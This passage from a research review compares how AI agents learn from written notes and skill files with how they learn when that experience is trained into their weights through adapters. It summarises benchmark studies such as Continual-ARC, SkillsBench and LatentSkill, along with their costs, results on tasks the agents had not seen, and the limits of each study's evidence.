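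*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives a more definite rule for what to train. An agent should first test its lessons in external storage, and only patterns it has verified repeatedly should enter the weights. Anything that changes quickly should stay in external storage.

### Training a model to use its notes

Developers can also combine the two routes by leaving the notes as text and training the model to use them. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports experiments with this approach. Engram sells memory systems that rely on training, so it has a commercial interest in the result. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

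Engram used three collections of company files. The first held about 100 million tokens of emails, memos and other documents from a fictional law firm. The second was the data warehouse of a fictional office-supplies business, and the third was Engram's own internal workspace. A separate agent wrote notes on each collection. Engram then optimised the reading agent's prompt with GEPA and trained the agent by reinforcement learning, using a LoRA adapter. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost. The notes, prompt and harness stayed fixed during the reinforcement learning, and the reading agent never wrote notes itself.

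In Engram's example task, a new engineer asks which setup instructions to follow. The agent finds a note saying that one document has replaced another, then opens the newer document for the details. A model has to learn when a note is enough and when to check the source.

Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on tasks outside the training set, depending on the collection. The untrained agent had the same notes and the same optimised prompt, so the gain came from the change in weights. The trained models also beat leading models that had the same notes. These results count against the strongest version of the view that written memory is enough, because training still added a lot to good notes and a good prompt.

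The model might have memorised facts about each company. Engram kept changing the notes to test whether the training would last. After 23 million tokens of edits, a model trained only on the first version still did better than an untrained one. Engram concludes that the model had learned general ways of using notes. This is plausible, but the result doesn't rule out some memorising, since many facts about a company stay true while its notes change.

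Researchers without Engram's commercial interest have also combined written memory with training in a similar way. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) gave an agent a complete plain-text log of its own history and a tool to search it for exact patterns, then trained the model by reinforcement learning. On a test of recall over long streams of text, it scored 95 to 97 per cent, while models trained with methods that discard or summarise old material scored at most 21 per cent. All the models had training, so the comparison supports keeping full logs but doesn't measure what the training added.

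### Why one skill file suits some models and not others

If reading notes is a skill that training gives a model, the same file should help some models more than others. Yang and Fan (2026) tested this in *Signal or Noise?* with 31 public skill files for web development. They matched the files to suitable programming projects to make 117 pairs, then ran four models on each pair with and without the file.

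On average, the files lowered each model's score by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The effect on one model hardly predicted the effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.12. In 74 per cent of pairs, the file helped at least one model and hurt at least one other. On one project, a file about optimising databases raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 each, while GPT-5.1's did not change. The text and the harness were the same, so any consistent differences must come from the models. But each result rests on three runs, and random variation pushes correlations towards zero, so the models may differ less than they appear to.

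Yang and Fan also tried irrelevant files of the same length. These hurt Sonnet and Qwen about as much as the relevant files did, which suggests that the extra text distracted the models. Irrelevant files hardly affected GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, but both did worse with the relevant ones, so the advice in those files seems to have misled them.

Other tests found more agreement between models. *SkillEval* (2026) compared how much skill files helped different models on a broader set of tasks. In 103 of 153 pairs of models, when two tasks were compared, the same task gained more for both models over 70 per cent of the time. The comparison left out cases where the gains were similar, so it provides little evidence about small effects. In *SkillCraft* (2026), four models reused skills that Claude had written for eight hard tasks, and all four succeeded every time. Agents could run those skills with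 a command, so they had little advice to interpret. Together, the studies suggest that a ready-made procedure, or a file with a large benefit, will help most models, while the value of general advice depends on the model using it.

Notes can also be rewritten to suit the model, instead of training the model to use them. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same written principles, or skills, at three levels of detail. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The smallest model did best with moderate detail and the two largest with the most. Qwen3-8B did best with no skills, winning 32.1 per cent of games, compared with 25.0 per cent with the moderate version. But when a stronger model rewrote the skills for Qwen3-8B, using its failures as a guide, Qwen3-8B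 won 57.9 per cent without any change to its weights. A company could therefore adapt its notes to the model, though it might have to do so again after every upgrade.

### Turning a skill file into weights

Developers can instead train the contents of a skill file into an adapter and leave the file out of the context window. *Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) does this separately for each skill.

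1. A language model reads the skill file and invents requests that call for the skill.
2. A model answers each request with the whole file in its context window.
3. The developers remove the file and train a LoRA adapter to give the same answers from the requests alone.
4. They store the adapter, which has about six million weights and takes up 24 megabytes.
5. When a task needs the skill, the harness loads the adapter. The context window contains only a short label for the skill.

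If M is the frozen model, x a request, t the skill file and A the adapter, training aims to make

(M + A)(x) ≈ M(x, t)

The method is a form of distillation, and it needs few examples. For one skill, 64 examples worked better than 16, 32 or 128.

Preparing a separate adapter for every file takes time. *LatentSkill* (2026) instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a skill file and produces the adapter directly.

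1. The hypernetwork reads one of about 171,000 public skill files and generates an adapter. The main model, with this adapter attached, has to reproduce the file without seeing it, or complete it if the hypernetwork saw only the beginning. The hypernetwork's weights change to reduce the errors, while the main model stays frozen.
2. The hypernetwork then trains on 737 records of a stronger model doing tasks. The adapter it generates from a skill file has to make the main model act as the stronger one did.
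3. For a new skill, the hypernetwork produces an adapter in a single pass, which the developers store.
4. The harness attaches the adapter at a chosen strength.

If W is one of the main model's matrices, and B and A are the two thin matrices that the hypernetwork generates for it, the model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the adapter's rank, here 8, and α sets its strength.

The table compares both methods against keeping the skill text in the context window. In Search-QA, the model answers questions by searching documents.

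| Method and test | No skill | Text in window | Adapter | Tokens saved against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-to-LoRA, 210 programming tasks | 28.1% | 25.7% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| LatentSkill, ALFWorld, familiar settings | 43.6% | 52.9% | 74.3% | 63.6% |
| LatentSkill, ALFWorld, new settings | 47.0% | 56.0% | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| LatentSkill, Search-QA | 28.1% | 32.6% | 35.6% | 71.8% |

Skill-to-LoRA's lead is small. It solved 65 tasks, against 59 with no skill and 54 with the full skill text, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The model also did worse with the skill text than with no skill, so the text was a weak baseline. On a smaller group of tasks, adapters for the correct skill solved 46.7 per cent, while adapters for the least similar skill solved 35.6 per cent, the same as the correct skill's text. The adapters seem to have learned something about programming tasks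 in general as well as their own skill.

LatentSkill's lead is larger, but its hypernetwork had learned from a stronger model's work on the same kinds of task, and the model reading the text had not. That training doesn't explain the whole lead, because a model that trained on the same records and kept the text won only 53.6 per cent of ALFWorld games in familiar settings. A model with a separate adapter for each skill, trained on those records, won 45.7 per cent, fewer than the untrained model with the text. Performance also depends on the adapter's strength, α. The model won 74.3 per cent of these games at α = 0.6 but only 22.9 per cent at α = 1.2.

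Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, found a less favourable result for adapters when the text was useful. They trained adapters for 41 skills by a method much like Zhang and Qi's and tested them on tasks that depended on the instructions in the skill files. The files raised the average score from 55.5 to 77.0 per cent, while the adapters alone raised it to between 65.6 and 68.0, about half the gain. An adapter may therefore lose much of what a good file provides, although it can do better than a file the model reads badly.

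### Cost, choice and the missing original

Training pays only if the agent uses the result often enough. If it costs F to train a skill in and each use then saves s, the company recovers its money after

N = F/s

uses. At 300 euros for training and half a cent saved per use, that is 60,000 uses. A busy support desk might get there in a month, but a firm that prepares one annual report never would. The count starts again when a procedure changes or the company moves to another base model. Engram says that training cost 5 to 30 per cent as much as building the notes and paid for itself within days. But that calculation compares its trained models with more expensive leading models, and it assumes a steady flow of questions.

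Training in the wrong material can also do lasting damage. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had small models do web research, turned the records into notes, trained the models to act as if they had the notes, and repeated the cycle. One round helped, but performance then collapsed under the usual training methods. Training on notes about particular cases, full of names and web addresses, soon left the model worse than it was at the start. Training on general principles kept working for longer, which supports training in habits and keeping details in external notes.

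Even principles could fail if the model was given all of them at once during training instead of only those relevant to each step. After three rounds of training this way, the model answered too early in 64 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues got more stable results by training on complete demonstrations from a model that had the notes than by correcting the attempts of the model being trained. Dorovatas and colleagues cite other research in which models forget less when they learn from their own attempts. That advantage may not last over many rounds, and few studies have tested more than one.

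Some tasks suit training better, and others suit written notes. Swadha and colleagues also trained an adapter on 1,477 expert games of ALFWorld. It won every game that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object, which takes a long fixed sequence of steps, but none that required two objects. Written skills did worse on the long sequences but won 35 to 43 per cent of the two-object games, where a rule such as going back for the second object is easy to state. Adding a 148-word skill to the adapter raised its overall score from 81.3 to 85.8 per cent, while an 847-word version lowered it to 71.6. The adapter had trained with no skill text in its context window, so a long text was unfamiliar input. Engram's models trained with their notes available, which is probably safer for a company that plans to keep using both notes and training.

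An adapter is also hard to turn back into a document. Swadha and colleagues trained models to write out the skill file from an adapter. When the adapter had learned only from answers, as in Skill-to-LoRA, the models recovered 1 to 2 per cent of the file's instructions. An agent that compared the ALFWorld adapter's play with the original model's wrote a useful new skill file, but agents without the adapter wrote equally good ones after trying the task and seeing their scores.

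Keeping the original file avoids this loss and lets developers train a new adapter when they change models. But the file may describe the adapter imperfectly, which matters to anyone who relies on the file for oversight. Zhang and Qi warn that an adapter learns the main effect of a skill and may drop its rare exceptions, so an agent may still need to read the file for those exceptions.

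## Whether learning from notes carries over to new tasks

An agent with good notes from a year of writing sales reports should find the next one easier, but whether it should also be better at a kind of report it has never produced is less clear. People who think written memory is enough for most work expect an agent to write down general lessons and apply them to unfamiliar tasks. People who think expertise has to be in the weights expect notes to help mainly with what they describe, and training to help more widely.

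GEPA's improved prompts raised scores on questions the model had not seen, but the questions were of a familiar kind. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the rules of the tasks are also new. It uses the same scale to score agents that keep notes and an agent that changes its weights. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood all work at Unify, a company that builds agent systems.

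### Puzzles that return with fresh inputs

The main experiments use puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest of three ARC collections. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for instance by enlarging every cell into a block. The solver has to work out the rule from a few examples and needs almost no other knowledge.

A learner works through a sequence of 200 puzzles built from 25 rules, each used eight times. A rule typically appears a few times, disappears and returns later, in one case after a gap of 141 puzzles. Software generates a new input each time, so repeating an old answer never works. A label identifies each returning rule.

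On each puzzle, the learner can ask for up to eight demonstrations, each showing another input with its correct output. It can also submit answers until one is right or eight are wrong, and the only feedback is whether each answer is correct. Each demonstration or wrong answer adds 1 to the learner's penalty. An unsolved puzzle adds the maximum of 16, so giving up early doesn't reduce the penalty.

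After the stream, the researchers freeze whatever the learner has kept and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. The seen test has four fresh puzzles for each of the 25 rules. The held-out test has 100 puzzles whose rules never appeared in the stream. The same learner also takes both tests with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If U₀ is the average share of the budget that the wiped learner uses, and U the share it uses with its memory, the share saved is

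S = (U₀ − U)/U₀

Suppose the wiped learner solves one puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer, which adds 4 to its total, and fails another, which adds 16. With its memory, it solves the first immediately, which adds 0, and also solves the second, which adds 5. Its total falls from 20 to 5, so S is 15/20, or 0.75. S is 0 if memory makes no difference and negative if memory raises the total.

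### What notes saved and what training saved

Lenton and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger one. Both models used prime-agent, a publicly available harness that lets an agent write notes, files and code for later sessions. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, used prime-agent and two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw.

Some agents used an unmodified harness. Others also had expert guidance to write a Python program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it, and run it when the rule appeared again. In one arrangement, GLM played the whole stream and wrote the notes, and Qwen then worked from those notes.

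The trained learner was Qwen with a LoRA adapter. The training method was DAgger, in which the student plays and a teacher then gives its own reply to each situation the student reached. The teacher was GLM, which was given a page of playing rules that the student never saw. Training moved the student's replies, including their reasoning, towards GLM's, and a new adapter could replace the current one about once a round. GLM supplied 21,047 replies over one stream.

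| Learner | Saved on seen rules | Saved on held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harness as supplied | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen with GLM's notes, both with expert guidance | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Qwen, trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM, harness as supplied, three runs | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GLM, with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna at high effort, three harnesses as supplied | −0.05 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
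| GPT-6 Luna at high effort, three harnesses with expert guidance | 0.62 to 0.72 | −0.02 to 0.13 |

Written memory worked well on returning rules when a capable model had guidance on what to store. Without guidance, the harnesses did worse than a simple program that kept every demonstration the model had paid for and showed it to the model again. That program saved 0.37 with Qwen and 0.44 with GLM.

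Notes helped very little on held-out rules. GLM's notes saved 0.08, which is probably a real effect, but the researchers needed 62 plays of the test, some with the notes and some with GLM's memory wiped, to establish it. GPT-6 Luna in hermes-agent saved 0.13, but so many learners took the test that this could be due to chance. Training saved 0.29 on held-out rules, about half of what it saved on seen rules.

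The trained student did even better when it learned from more users. In a second version of the experiment, one agent served two or four users at once, each with 25 rules of their own. The share saved on held-out rules rose to 0.40 with two users and was 0.39 with four. Retraining the four-user student from scratch on all its data raised the share to 0.46, so the student had not learned all it could from the games the first time. More users brought both more data and more variety, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

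### Why the notes did not help

Some failures on returning rules had simple causes. GLM wrote down a rule for each of the 25 puzzle types, but prime-agent listed only six notes at the start of a puzzle, and it picked them before GLM had seen which rule was back. GLM already had a note about the rule on 154 returns, but that note was on the list only 40 times. On those 40 puzzles, GLM used 10.6 per cent of its budget and solved every one. On the other 114, it used 23.7 per cent, close to what it used with no memory.

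The harnesses failed at different points with GPT-6 Luna. In prime-agent, a note lasts beyond the session only if the agent marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did. hermes-agent loaded skill files on almost every return, but they mostly contained general advice, which didn't lower the cost. openclaw's consolidation step promotes a memory once the agent has searched for it often enough, but no memory qualified.

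Asking the agents to save anything useful helped only some of them. GPT-6 Luna's saving on seen rules in prime-agent rose to 0.42. In openclaw, it wrote dozens of notes, many named after a particular rule, but almost never opened them.

Qwen sometimes failed to solve a puzzle even when the right folder held a correct program. With both models following the expert guidance, Qwen opened GLM's program for the rule on 30 of the last 50 puzzles in the stream. The program gave the right answer for 27 of them, but Qwen solved only 17 of the 30. Twice it ran a correct program on a grid it had miscopied.

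However, retrieval does not explain the result on held-out rules. Lenton and colleagues put all 71 files that GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's context window for every puzzle. Qwen then saved 0.64 on seen rules, about as much as the trained student, but only 0.02 on held-out rules, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also had GLM write Qwen a letter of advice for future unseen puzzles, but it did not help on held-out rules either.

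Some transfer was reasonable to expect because the software behind the stream builds its rules from a shared library of 160 small functions, such as filling cells or shifting objects, and the held-out puzzles involve many of the same operations. An agent that stored these functions instead of whole solutions could have reused them. The researchers told GLM to do this and showed it examples. GLM stored 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called a single function containing the whole solution, and there were no savings on held-out rules.

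GLM then received ready-to-use functions for the stream's rules. It used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten, and its costs again did not fall. But GLM had limited room to improve. With expert guidance and no memory, it already solved about 96 per cent of held-out puzzles, and demonstrations made up most of its costs. A library of functions cannot identify which rule a new puzzle follows, so a solver still needs at least one demonstration.

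The agents' programs failed to transfer because each described one puzzle type, and neither GLM nor Qwen used them to get better at working out a new type. The sample-size theorem of Xu and colleagues does not predict this failure, because the agents had explicit rules, written as working programs, rather than stored answers.

### How much the training result shows

Qwen improved partly by learning to use the harness. Before training, it often failed to write its moves in a form the software could read. It solved 18 of the 100 held-out puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a plain loop with no harness. After training it solved 49, so it had also become better at the puzzles. But the score of 0.29 compares it with the untrained model in the harness, where that model performed worse than in the plain loop. The untrained model used about 73 per cent of its budget on held-out puzzles in the plain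 loop, and the trained one used 60 per cent in the harness. By that comparison, training saved roughly 0.17.

A page of text could also supply some of the gain. When the researchers gave the untrained student the playing rules that its teacher had read, the student saved 0.09 on held-out puzzles. Among other changes, it answered less often before seeing any demonstrations. This is good evidence that text about how to approach a task can help with tasks it doesn't describe. However, the researchers supplied that page, and nothing the agents wrote for Qwen had a similar effect. Training saved 0.19 more than the page did.

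The two routes also used very different amounts of teaching material. GLM's replies came to 21.3 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as all its saved files. The replies showed how a better player reasons from the positions Qwen reached, whereas the files mostly contained solutions. A fairer comparison would have GLM turn those same replies into the best notes it could.

Training also depended on having a better player to copy. The researchers tried a form of reinforcement learning that used only the student's own results, but it stalled because the student won too few games to learn from. They also tried training the student on replies it wrote after seeing the teacher's move, but it often mistook the suggestion for a move it had already made, and it ended up worse than before. A company that uses one of the strongest available models may have no better model to use as a teacher.

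Training also helped much less than switching to a better model. GLM, untrained and with its notes wiped, solved about 94 per cent of the held-out puzzles. The trained Qwen solved half of them, after 263 hours of GPU time costing about $1,180, plus $71 for GLM's replies. This supports Letta's argument that the next release can do much of what training would do, at least for owners of small models. The result doesn't show how much training would add to a leading model.

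Lenton and colleagues trained only Qwen. They could not train GPT-6 Luna because its weights are closed, and they tested Kimi K3.1 Pro with written memory only, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 collection. Software that stored a checked program for each rule saved 0.92 on seen rules and nothing on new ones. Stored solutions can therefore fail to transfer even with stronger models, but the evidence that training succeeds comes from one small model and one set of 25 to 100 rules.

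Abstract puzzles are also an unusually hard test of whether notes help with new tasks. A new ARC rule shares no facts with the old ones, so only skill can carry over. In a company, a new kind of report often uses the same tables, people and conventions as earlier reports, so a note about any of these would help.

### Lessons in an adapter or in a file

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without a stronger teacher. When the agent fails a task, it reviews the attempt, writes at most 24 short examples of what it should have done, and trains a small LoRA adapter on them. Training takes about a minute and a half, not counting the time to write the examples. The agent stores the adapter and loads it when a similar task comes up.

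The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web searches and other tools, to compare places to keep such lessons. The agent's success rate was 10.3 percentage points higher with the lessons in adapters than with them in the context window. Adapters also beat a shared skill file in which the agent collected its lessons. With adapters, success rose from 38.8 to 55.8 per cent. Part of this gain came from repeated attempts, since simply attempting each task three times raised success by 10.9 points.

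These figures are for tasks the agent had already failed once. For new tasks, Kansal and colleagues report that adapters trained only on easier GAIA tasks raised success on harder ones by 10.5 points. Three adapters trained on one group of office tasks raised success on another group from 75.0 to 87.5 per cent. These results agree with Continual-ARC and show that weight updates can transfer to new tasks without a better model doing the teaching.

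It also shows that storing lessons in weights does not remove the retrieval problem. The agent picks an adapter by comparing task descriptions, much as it would pick a note, and it did worse with the wrong adapter than with none. A single adapter for all the lessons worked less well than separate ones.

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, got the opposite result with a simulated robot arm, which a model had to guide to within five centimetres of a cube. A teacher version of the model could look up lessons and pictures from its own past attempts. Tu trained adapters on the teacher's attempts and registered the main comparisons before training began. Including the lessons in the training material added one percentage point to the success rate, which could easily be chance. Letting a trained model look up the lessons while it worked added 23 points in the planned comparison and 34 points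 in a comparison with identical weights. The original model, without an adapter, did nearly as well once it had the lessons.

Tu's explanation is that training taught the model a correction that was right on average, while the stored lessons supplied one suited to the cube's position. The experiment had too few trials to rule out a modest benefit from training. On a second, harder task, the advantage of looking up lessons was only six points and not statistically significant. The task stayed the same when the cube moved, so the experiment is closer to the return test than to the transfer test.

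Tu also describes a study by Wu and colleagues of agents that operate graphical interfaces. In that study, procedures and facts about the current state did better in context, while general lessons and knowledge of where to find things on the screen did better in the weights.

Training can also transfer badly. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents on easier tasks in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, then tested them on harder kinds of tasks they had not seen. With a LoRA adapter alone, performance on the harder tasks often collapsed. Agents generally did best when they used retrieved records of past attempts in both training and testing. Like Engram's results, this fits the view that notes and training work best together.

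### Reflections from a trained module

*ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of helping a frozen model with new problems. In one, the agent retrieves its earlier solutions to similar problems. In the other, a separate model has learned from thousands of examples what tends to go wrong in such problems, or how to break a question into parts. The agent reads this model's comment on the new problem before answering, so it receives as text what the separate model learned through weight updates.

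The table gives the percentages solved when the agent was Llama-3.1-8B, an older small model.

| Test | No help | Retrieved solutions | Trained module |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.2 | 79.6 | 82.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.6 | 64.8 | 67.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 73.0 | 68.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 57.7 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (the same kind of questions) | 40.3 | 80.3 | 88.7 |

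The module did better on programming and answering questions, and retrieval did better on mathematics, where a worked solution to a similar problem is especially useful. Using both raised the mathematics score to 75.5 per cent.

This is weaker evidence about weights than it looks, because the module had learned from comments by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, while the retrieved solutions were the agent's own. When Llama wrote the training comments itself, the module scored 78.0 per cent on HumanEval, slightly below retrieval, though it kept its lead on HotpotQA. With a much larger agent, retrieval scored higher than the module on HotpotQA, at 83.3 per cent against 79.7. Yao and colleagues think the module helps mainly because its comments are more varied. If so, a more varied set of notes might have some of the same effect.

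### Facts that generalise better from context

A comparison is cleaner if the same documents go into the context window in one condition and into training in the other. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They invented facts in nonsense words so that the model could not have learned them already.

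The model was better at two kinds of inference when it had the documents in its context window than when it had trained on them. In the first kind, a document might state that femp are more dangerous than glon, and the test asks whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In the second, a document states that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, which implies that all troff are yomp. The difference was greatest for descriptions of fictional celebrities. After training on sentences that gave the name before the description, the model could almost never name the celebrity from the description, but it was nearly always right with the same sentences in context.

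Context had little advantage in the hardest test, where the model learned only which larger category something belonged to and had to infer all its other properties from that. Context again did better in preliminary tests with an invented mathematical procedure, especially when there were few examples.

The researchers then improved training by having a model read the documents in context and write out what followed from them, such as the reversed statements, and adding these inferences to the training material. Training then worked about as well as using the documents in context, and in many cases better. This suggests writing out what follows from an agent's notes before training on them, which a consolidation step could do.

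Lampinen and colleagues tested one model, now old, mostly on facts rather than skills, so their results don't contradict Continual-ARC, where the student had to get better at solving problems. But the results are evidence against a general claim that knowledge is more flexible once it is in the weights. The status code for cancelled orders is the kind of fact they studied, and an agent that has to combine it with other facts is probably better off reading it from notes than having it in its weights.

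Earlier research also gives no simple ranking of fine-tuning and in-context learning. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using the same models and number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data.

Some evidence suggests that written lessons can carry over between ARC puzzles too. *ArcMemo* (2025) had a model write down concepts from puzzles it had solved and read them when it attempted others. Adding new notes during the test raised the model's score from 67.7 to 70.0 per cent when it had two retries, but with no retries the score fell from 56.7 to 56.0 per cent. The gain is small and scores vary from run to run, so the result only modestly weakens the case that notes don't transfer.

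### An experiment that would settle the point

The most useful next experiment would repeat Continual-ARC's comparison on a strong open-weight model that can already operate its harness. Xu and colleagues' proposed experiment has the right basic design, using the same experience for notes alone, for training alone, and for both, but Continual-ARC suggests several additions.

The model would first attempt a few hundred tasks, receiving the same feedback in every condition. In one condition, it would turn the full record into notes, with instructions to cover how to approach unfamiliar tasks as well as the tasks it had seen. All the notes would go into the context window, so that poor retrieval could not affect the result. In another condition, the researchers would train an adapter on the same record, without help from a stronger model. They would repeat the training several times, because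 a single run might do well by chance. Some held-out tasks would share facts with the earlier ones, as tasks in a company do, and others would share only methods.

If the trained copy did clearly better even on tasks that shared facts, and the next model release did not narrow the gap, it would be hard to argue that notes are enough for most work. If a copy with good notes matched the trained copy on tasks that shared only methods, that kind of expertise would not need to be in the weights. A copy with both training and notes might beat a copy with only one, as in the experiments with retrieved records, and that result would favour using them together.

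## Which skills agents have learned from files

In Continual-ARC, stored programs helped agents solve repeated puzzles but barely helped with new ones. Other researchers have tested learning from files on tasks from data analysis to translation. The evidence is strongest for skills that people already write down for each other, and weakest for taste and physical skill.

### Procedures, tool quirks and local conventions

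*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skill files help with professional work. Its 87 tasks include analysing company filings, laboratory data and network attacks, and most would take a specialist more than an hour. Contributors wrote or chose the skill files independently of the tasks, and reviewers rejected any file that gave away a solution. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the files and three times without, and automatic tests marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

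The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Pass rates rose by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models learn more about the last two fields in training. On one intrusion-detection task, the agents failed all 54 attempts without the files and passed 44 of 54 with them.

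Agents would probably gain less from the files on ordinary work, because the researchers dropped candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. Yang and Fan's public files for web development, which were not selected this way, lowered scores slightly on average.

The most useful files contained details that an agent could not easily guess, such as where to find the right data, how to read an odd file format and which settings to use in a script. Collins would call most of this relational knowledge, since somebody knew it and could state it. Compact files added 19.0 points and standard-length files added 21.5, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7.

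Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files before attempting each task.

| Agent | No file | Human-selected files | Files the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The agents did worse with files they had written themselves than with no files. Sometimes they never opened the files, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the files stated errors as fact. The loss was much smaller, at 1.3 points, on an earlier release of the benchmark, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills. But the tasks have changed since then, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores between releases.

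These agents wrote their files before they had tried anything, so the files could contain only what the model already believed, and the result doesn't rule out learning by writing. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested files based on experience. A strong model attempted each task, and software turned its verified attempts into skill files. Three weaker models then did the same tasks with and without the files. The files raised their pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. The main experiments did not test new tasks, and Chalef and his co-authors work for Zep, which sells the software. In a separate experiment on ALFWorld, files made from a small model's own attempts gave a gain at least similar to one other researchers had reported for repeated fine-tuning.

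An agent also has to find the right file. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Agents performed best when told to load the right files. Their performance fell substantially when they had to choose which files to load, and again when the researchers mixed in distracting files from a collection of 34,000.

### What a skill file causes

An agent can score higher with a skill file for several reasons. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate tools and skills, and examines 35 studies in detail. It distinguishes five things a study might measure: whether the agent can see a skill, whether a search finds it, whether the agent loads it, whether the agent follows it, and whether the task succeeds. A file can change the result even if the agent never loads it, because the file's name and description are already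 in the context window.

Comparing tasks where an agent opened a file with tasks where it did not can mislead, because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent opens its file on 50 easy tasks and passes 80 per cent of them, then skips the file on 50 hard tasks and passes 40 per cent. The file seems to add 40 points, but if the agent would have passed 85 per cent of the easy tasks without it, the file lowered its success rate on those tasks by 5 points. Zhang cites a study by Cho and Park in which agents succeeded more often on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they skipped it, but less often than on those same tasks with skills turned off.

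Comparing the same tasks can mislead too. If an agent opens a file only when it gets stuck, the runs in which it opened the file were already going badly, while the matching runs without the file may have started well. The safer method is to include every task, whether or not the agent opened anything. If μ₁(x) is the chance of passing task x with the file available and μ₀(x) the chance without it, the effect of providing the file is the average over all tasks of

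μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

SkillsBench estimates this quantity, so its main result does not depend on when agents chose to open a file. It does not show whether the same computing budget would have helped more if used another way. Zhang describes a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from added skills could disappear when the agent without them was given 15 steps instead of 10 and a shortened version of each page.

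Counts of tasks that a file "helped" or "hurt" can also reflect chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task whether or not it has a file, and runs once each way, the file will appear to help a quarter of the time and hurt a quarter of the time. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with files. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four attempts out of 54, which could easily be chance. But SkillsBench also reports plausible causes found in the records, such as files that prescribed a needlessly heavy method or replaced a better one the agent would have used without them.

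### Rules of an unfamiliar world

People can write a skill file only for work they understand. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to discover the rules before it can store them. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the building game Minecraft, introduced the skill library for this purpose. It wrote short programs for tasks in the game, ran them, used the results to fix them and stored the ones that worked. Zhou and colleagues treat it as the standard example of an agent that turns successful attempts into skills.

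*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) compared two ways of recording such rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no instructions. The player gets a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, seven unexplained actions and a reset, and must work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and the layout, the objects and the way to win can change between them.

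The first agent kept its memory as prose. It inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, recorded this under "confirmed mechanics" and then treated it as fact. In another game, it cleared the first level on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second because it relied on the same theory. It also condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106, discarding detail it might have used to find its mistakes.

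Later agents kept most of their knowledge as Python scripts. The harness recorded every action and the resulting grid in a log, and gave the agent only the log's location. The agent had to write a script that read the log to find out even the current state of the game.

A script can expose an error that prose hides. Suppose an agent believes that every move shortens the bar by one cell. As a sentence in a notes file, this belief looks the same whether it is true or false, and the agent will discover a mistake only if it happens to notice one. As a script, the belief becomes a prediction:

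1. Read the length of the bar at the start of the log.
2. For each recorded action, subtract one.
3. Compare the prediction with the bar the log recorded.
4. Stop at the first difference and print the action.

If the script stops at action 37, where the player walked into a wall and the bar stayed the same, the agent knows that the rule is wrong and where to look for a better one. To write the script, the agent also has to decide details that the sentence left out, such as whether a blocked move counts. The check doesn't affect the score, which counts only game actions.

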